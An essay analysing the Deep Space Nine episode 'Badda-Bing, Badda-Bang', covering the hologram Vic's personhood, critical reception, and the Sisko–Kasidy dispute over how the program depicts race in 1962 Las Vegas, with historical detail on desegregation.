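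DeCandido, who reviewed both *Deep Space Nine* and *Voyager*, doesn't think Vic is a person. His recap of *Latent Image* calls *Voyager*'s Doctor a person who is no longer just a program, but his column on "It's Only a Paper Moon" says of Vic that "he's still a hologram—garbage in, garbage out." This contrast is too sharp, because DeCandido's evidence for the Doctor is that friendship came to influence a decision his original program would have made without it. Vic gave up his new life for Nog's sake, which looks like the same kind of evidence, even if Ezri had to nudge him. The Doctor's case is stronger mainly because his breakdown harms him and helps nobody, so it is hard to explain as good service to a user.

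In one respect the *Deep Space Nine* crew behave better than Janeway. They respect Vic's refusal from the beginning, while she needs most of an episode to get that far. But they never say why, and they don't discuss any other question his case raises. Bashir owns the program and Quark owns the room it runs in, but nobody mentions that either of them might claim a say in what happens to Vic.

The crew doesn't hold Felix responsible either. If Vic is a person, Felix put his life in danger to keep the customers from getting bored, but only Vic takes it that way: "I can't believe Felix would do that to me." O'Brien, standing in the wrecked suite with a beaten Vic, remarks almost admiringly that Felix doesn't fool around when he designs a program. At the end, Kira asks Bashir to tell Felix that they have shut the lid on his jack-in-the-box, as if he were a friend who had set them a good puzzle.

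In his 2014 Tor.com review of "His Way," DeCandido enjoyed Darren's performance but complained that Vic's program raises "ethical conundrums" that the show never has "the remotest interest in investigating." The casino episode supports his complaint. A commenter on his later column similarly argues that running Vic's program all day puts him in much the same position as Voyager's Doctor, and that the series does disappointingly little with this.

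### Vic as a fictional character

Britt, writing for Inverse, connects the episode with machine minds by grouping Vic with Data and the Doctor as examples of Star Trek's cautious optimism about self-aware AIs. He argues that the franchise treats AIs as suspect when they control large networks and as acceptable when they live within narrow limits. Vic mostly fits the second group, though he can walk into other people's programs. But this argument better explains why Star Trek presents Vic as likable than why the crew should save him.

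Behr thought it natural that Odo, Kira and Nog would want to help Vic, the "lightbulb" who had helped them, according to his remarks in the *Deep Space Nine Companion*, which the m0vie blog quotes. He reasoned that viewers care about Star Trek characters who aren't real, so "we decided to do a show about our characters caring about Vic."

Darren Mooney of the m0vie blog builds on this to read the episode as a portrait of fandom. The crew are fans of Vic the way other people are fans of Star Trek. They stand around in Ops discussing the gangsters like colleagues discussing last night's television, until their boss asks when they plan to go back to work. Las Vegas is about as foreign to Kira, Odo and Nog as their world is to the audience, and they love it anyway. The production notes in the MetaFilter thread support Mooney's reading. According to them, Behr knew that some fans disliked Vic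 and wrote Sisko as their stand-in, reasoning that if Sisko could come around, anyone could.

On this reading, the episode has much less to do with whether machines can be persons. Viewers' affection for Kira is real, but she gets nothing from it and suffers no loss when the series ends. If Vic is to the crew what Kira is to viewers, the crew can care about him even if he is not a person. It is also less surprising that nobody worries about Frankie, since fans want the hero to win and rarely grieve for the villain.

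But Vic, unlike a fictional character such as Kira, can interact with his admirers. He knows them by name, advises them about love, did them favors before they did him any, and objected to having his memory wiped. Robinson, who also sees Vic as the closest the writers could come to giving their fictional characters a fictional character of their own, concedes that calling him fictional is a stretch. Behr's explanation has the same complication, because it has the crew returning a favor, which implies that Vic can benefit from it.

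The episode is therefore mainly about loyalty, and it takes for granted that Vic deserves it. The argument against resetting him is good if things can matter to him, and the heist is a sensible precaution even if they only might. But apart from Vic's own word, the episode offers little new evidence that things do matter to him, so a skeptic like Worf would have little reason to change his mind.

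## How the episode was received, and the dispute over race

Early reviewers wrote more about whether the series could spare an hour for Vic than about whether he is a person. In March 1999, Epsicokhan gave the episode two and a half stars out of four. He had run out of patience with light episodes because the characters were at war and about eleven hours of the series were left. Parts of the first three acts bored him, but he enjoyed the robbery and the closing duet.

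The episode had a Nielsen rating of 4.1, so about 4 percent of American homes with a television, or roughly four million, watched it. Later opinion has been mostly favorable. Charlie Jane Anders put it among the worst holodeck episodes, but the entertainment site CBR ranked it 17th among the best in 2019, and ScreenRant called it the seventh-funniest Star Trek episode in 2020. In *Star Trek Deep Space Nine Rewatch Seventh Season Overview* (2015), DeCandido welcomes it as comic relief. Doux Reviews gives it five out of five and says it's delicious because it doesn't make much sense. After James Darren died in September 2024, aged 88, Britt chose it for his tribute as the most typical Vic episode, ahead of "It's Only a Paper Moon."

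### The women's roles

Kira, a former Bajoran resistance fighter, spends most of her time in the casino flirting with Frankie. Epsicokhan called her a "clichéd sexy distraction" and found the scenes boring and insulting to the character. Green had the same complaint about all three women on the team, who play a gold-digging moll, a hard-luck waitress and a Southern damsel in distress. But Oshiro loved Kira as a femme fatale.

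Felix left the racism of 1962 out of his program and could have left out the sexism too, so the setting doesn't excuse the plan, even though a gangster of the time might well have underestimated a glamorous woman. Green found it ironic that Sisko objects to the way the program treats the period's racism but doesn't mention the sexism.

### The argument between Sisko and Kasidy

At first Sisko seems to think only that the rescue is a waste of time. When Kasidy presses him, he says his problem is Las Vegas in 1962, where Black people weren't very welcome. They could be performers or janitors, he says, "but customers? Never."

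Kasidy replies that this may have been true of the real city but isn't true of Vic's, where neither she nor Sisko's son Jake has ever felt uncomfortable. Sisko objects to Vic's for that very reason. "That's the lie," he says, in dialogue quoted by the m0vie blog. He says it wasn't an easy time for "our people" and he won't pretend that it was.

Kasidy then grants that Vic's isn't accurate, but says it isn't meant to be, because it shows how things could have been and should have been. Sisko answers that they cannot ignore the truth about the past. Kasidy replies that going to Vic's won't make them forget where they came from, but it does remind them that they are no longer bound by any limitations, "except the ones we impose on ourselves."

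Kasidy's second argument is much better than her first. A pleasant evening at Vic's doesn't show whether the setting is honest. But a lie has to deceive somebody, and she and Sisko both know what the real Las Vegas was like, so for them the program is no more dishonest than any other historical fantasy. Sisko's objection is stronger for the other visitors. Kira and Nog aren't from Earth and have no particular reason to know about segregation. Nog lived in Vic's hotel for weeks and could easily have come away thinking that anyone could get a room on the Strip in 1962.

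### Benny Russell

Sisko has a personal reason to care about this. In "Far Beyond the Stars," which aired a year earlier, he has a vision of himself as Benny Russell, a Black science fiction writer in the 1950s. Benny's magazine hides his race from its readers. As Epsicokhan's review describes, the editor tells Benny and the only woman on the staff to oversleep on the day of the staff photograph. Benny then writes a story about a space station with a Black captain, and the editor turns it down, saying, "People won't accept it. It's not believable" (quoted in The Appendix's *Futures on Demand*).

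Kasidy also has a double in the vision, Benny's girlfriend Cassie. While dancing with Cassie, Benny suddenly finds that he is Sisko dancing with Kasidy. The Avocado's *You Talking Trek to Me?* (2022) singles out this moment for how disorienting it is.

The vision explains why segregation isn't just ancient history to Sisko, though Mooney warns against treating it as his only reason. Sisko was proud of his heritage long before it, and the African art in his quarters shows this. (Mooney also points out that Sisko has no such trouble with the baseball of the same period, and thinks he may simply have a blind spot.)

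Benny's story also supports Kasidy's argument. He lived in a world where he couldn't appear in a staff photograph, so he wrote about one where a Black man could command a space station. Like Vic's lounge, his story shows how things should be. But Benny set it in the future, so nobody could mistake it for a record of the 1950s, whereas Felix gave his improved world a real place and date.

### Was it really "never"?

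Sisko is mostly right about Las Vegas from the Second World War to 1960, but he is out of date about 1962.

Black customers could gamble downtown in the early 1930s. According to Fitzgerald's *Civil Rights in a Resort City*, the Fremont Street clubs were competing hard for business, and many owners already knew Black residents as regulars from when the clubs were taverns. The clubs began turning Black customers away toward the end of the decade, partly to please tourists who expected segregation. Hovanes (2020) reports in *The African American Civil Rights Experience in Nevada, 1900–1979* that Black residents remembered some flexibility until about 1943. After the war, white-owned hotels and casinos across the state adopted segregation as a policy.

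PBS's *African Americans in Las Vegas* describes the Strip of the 1950s much as Sisko does. Black employees worked mostly out of the guests' sight. Black stars filled the showrooms, but the resorts wouldn't let them gamble or stay the night. Sammy Davis Jr. recalled that for twenty minutes on stage "our skin had no color," and that afterward the performers had to leave through the kitchen with the garbage.

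Even then there were a few exceptions. An NAACP official listed Nat King Cole, Eartha Kitt and the boxer Sugar Ray Robinson as guests the hotels accepted. The Moulin Rouge, an integrated hotel and casino, opened in May 1955 at the edge of the Westside, the district where Black residents had to live. Frank Sinatra and Davis both performed there, but it closed that October, as the National Park Service's *Nevada Moulin Rouge Hotel* records.

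The change came in March 1960. James McMillan, a dentist who led the Las Vegas NAACP, gave the authorities thirty days to desegregate the city or face a protest. Washington (1960), in *Race Bias Shocking in Las Vegas*, called the city "a virtual hell-hole of racial prejudice," but also reported that four Strip hotels, including the Sands, where the Rat Pack performed, had already said they didn't discriminate.

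The day before the protest, McMillan's side reached an agreement with the mayor and leading businessmen. The Moulin Rouge agreement let Black customers gamble, see shows and stay in the resorts. (Sources date it to either March 25 or March 26. The Nevada Governor's Office's *Moulin Rouge Agreement Day in Nevada* clears this up: the *Las Vegas Sun* reported on the 26th that the two sides had come to terms the day before.)

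Black people had been able to be customers on the Strip for two years by 1962, so "never" is wrong. If Felix had set his program in 1959, Sisko would have been very nearly right. His milder statement, that Black people weren't very welcome, is more accurate. The agreement had little legal force. Nevada set up an Equal Rights Commission in 1961, but the state senate took away much of the power the governor wanted it to have, according to the Las Vegas public radio station KNPR (2015). No state law opened every casino until 1965. We also can't tell from the agreement how many Black tourists took up the offer in its first two years, and a mixed crowd like the one at Vic's may still have been rare.

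Sisko's remark about performers and janitors was also still close to the truth in 1962. The agreement didn't cover front-of-house jobs at the Strip casinos, according to the City of Las Vegas' *The Lasting Impact of the Moulin Rouge Hotel Casino*. Those jobs weren't covered until a 1971 federal consent decree, which named seventeen hotel casinos and five unions, according to Las Vegas Black Image.

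He is less accurate when he says that the civil rights movement was still in its infancy. The Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the Montgomery bus boycott had begun the following year, and Las Vegas had had a branch of the NAACP since 1926.

Neither Sisko nor Kasidy mentions the agreement, although it would have improved her case. Black residents of Las Vegas had just won the right to sit at casino tables, so a Black customer at one in 1962 was historically possible as well as a picture of how things should have been. The program is still misleading because it leaves out both the segregation and the struggle against it.

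Britt suggests that the gangsters' casino is probably closer to the real Las Vegas than Vic's lounge, and that Sisko joins the robbery because he sees that the fantasy is better than what would replace it. The casino is rougher than the lounge, but it isn't any more segregated. Kasidy plays the slot machines in full view of a guard, and Frankie is happy to have Sisko as a high roller. According to UNLV's *Black History Month Nevada Retrospective*, the mobsters who owned real casinos kept Black customers out for business reasons, to please white gamblers from places like Mississippi and the Texas oil fields. Felix left this exclusion out of the gangster plot too.

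### Why Behr wrote the scene

Behr gave two reasons for making Sisko object. One was that he didn't want viewers, especially younger ones, to think that Black people had filled the nightclubs and casinos of Las Vegas in 1962. "That just didn't happen," he said, which is too strong for the same reason as Sisko's "never." Behr thought that if somebody with Sisko's knowledge of history raised the point before going to Vic's, the audience would know that Las Vegas had been "very, very, very white."

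His other reason, according to the MetaFilter thread, was to win over the fans who disliked Vic by making Sisko their stand-in. This fits poorly with the first purpose, which requires the audience to believe Sisko, because he also has to drop his objection and start enjoying himself. The fans' objection was mostly a matter of taste, but Sisko's is about history and is largely correct. The script therefore has Kasidy win him over without ever showing that he is wrong.

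Avery Brooks evidently accepted this. Darren told Stobie that Brooks could have fought the script because of its subject and would have won, since he had the final say on such things. Darren guessed that Brooks didn't fight it partly because he had seen that Darren wasn't prejudiced, though Darren also described him as a very private man. A commenter on Jammer's Reviews suspects that the writers added the argument to satisfy Brooks, but neither Behr nor Darren says so.

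### Objections to the scene

Epsicokhan wanted the episode to spend more time on race. The subject surprised him, although he had wondered about it a little earlier, while Kasidy was chatting with a white guard. He believed that no Star Trek character had ever before called himself Black in dialogue. Even "Far Beyond the Stars" had kept racism in the 1950s, and when Sisko thought back on the vision at the end, he talked about whether Benny was real and not about what Benny had suffered as a Black man. Epsicokhan thought the series had finally found a way to discuss race without spoiling its picture of the 24th century, and was disappointed when it "promptly steamrollers through it." A few words from Kasidy change Sisko's mind, and nobody brings up race again.

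He asked whether the writers had merely wanted to cover themselves. Behr's account suggests that this is close to the truth, since he describes the scene as a clarification to make before Sisko goes to Vic's. His account also explains why the episode then drops the subject. Once viewers knew that the real Las Vegas was different, the robbery could start.

Oshiro was glad that the episode criticized this kind of fantasy at all. As a Latinx viewer, he says, he couldn't enjoy the crew's Alamo program either, because he would be fighting on the side of people who took land from people like his ancestors. (Green had also brought up the Alamo, but as an example of where such scruples might lead if applied consistently.) But Oshiro objects to Kasidy's line about self-imposed limits. People who want to deny racism often tell its victims that they are only limiting themselves, and he thinks it's worse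 to hear this from a Black woman. In his view, the history of racism in the United States is what limited Sisko.

Kasidy's line is partly defensible. She says that they are "no longer" bound, which concedes that the limits used to be real, and human racism is supposed to be over in her century. Within the story, she may be right. But Behr wrote the scene for viewers in 1999. Armin Shimerman, who played Quark, said of "Far Beyond the Stars" that the prejudice of the fifties is "still there," according to a MetaFilter thread on that episode. To a viewer who knows this, Kasidy's line sounds like advice for the present, and it is bad advice. She also leaves Sisko with the problem, as if his reluctance to visit Vic's were the last barrier.

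Other fans thought the episode shouldn't have raised the subject. Gene Roddenberry, who created Star Trek, imagined a future in which humanity had left racism behind, and several commenters on Jammer's Reviews argue that a 24th-century man would never say "our people" unless he meant all humans. One thinks the phrase damages Roddenberry's vision more than anything the Federation does in the Dominion War. Another calls it borderline xenophobic. Mooney found cruder versions of the complaint, in which fans accused Sisko of playing "the race card."

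This objection is the weakest, because a society can get rid of racism and still remember it. One commenter replies that people in Ireland are still angry about Cromwell's 1649 attack on Drogheda. Others point out that Sisko had experienced segregation himself only a year before, through his vision of Benny. A better question from the same comments is why Kasidy, who had no such vision, understands him immediately. He could easily have told her about it.

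It would also be odd to apply the rule only to Sisko. O'Brien uses the holosuite to fight the Battle of Clontarf, which took place in Ireland in 1014, and Worf often talks about Klingon tradition. Mooney observes that some fans readily accept Worf's heritage but balk at Sisko's.

### Kilgore's and Mooney's defenses

The scholar De Witt Douglas Kilgore admires the phrase "our people." He discusses the scene in *The Best Is Yet to Come* (2014), a chapter named after the song at the end of the episode. The rest of the title differs between sources. Skiffy and Fanty's review of the collection, *Black and Brown Planets*, gives it as "Reform Astrofuturism," while a Portuguese university's catalog has "Reform Afrofuturism." The first is almost certainly right, because the catalog also drops "Nine" from the name of the series, and Kilgore's earlier book on race and hopes for a better society in space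 is titled *Astrofuturism*.

In a passage Mooney quotes, Kilgore calls the scene remarkable for commercial television as well as for Star Trek. Sisko is talking to a woman from his own background rather than explaining himself to a white outsider, and "our" includes her in his concern. Kasidy answers as a member of the same community, with a different opinion. Kilgore contrasts this with Uhura and Sulu, the Black and Asian officers of the original series, who never had the chance to remember and speak this way.

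This answers the fans who object to the word "our," and it partly answers Epsicokhan, because a short scene can still do something new. It doesn't fully answer Oshiro. It's good that the episode lets two Black characters disagree about how to treat the past, but one of them can still make a bad argument.

Mooney also defends the ending. He notes that Sisko's voice is literally heard in the duet, and thinks Sisko is free to enjoy Vic's once he has said what he thinks, because people can love something and still be honest about its faults. That's a sensible way to treat old films and Star Trek itself. It suits Sisko less well, because he objected to the program's false picture of the past, which doesn't change, and nobody suggests asking Felix to add any of the history.

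The reviewer at Doux Reviews, who worked for years in social justice, can't say whether Kasidy's argument is convincing. The reviewer thinks people need both the hope she offers and Sisko's insistence on what happened, at different times, and that the episode balances the two very well.

Television producers have faced the same choice. Mooney notes that Russell T. Davies deliberately gave *Doctor Who* diverse historical settings because he thought it more important for young viewers to accept people who look different than to see an accurate past. Behr was also thinking of young viewers, but he worried that they would believe what they saw. He kept the mixed crowd at Vic's and had Sisko say that it was historically inaccurate. This works for anyone who sees "Badda-Bing, Badda-Bang," but not for viewers who know Vic's only from "His Way."
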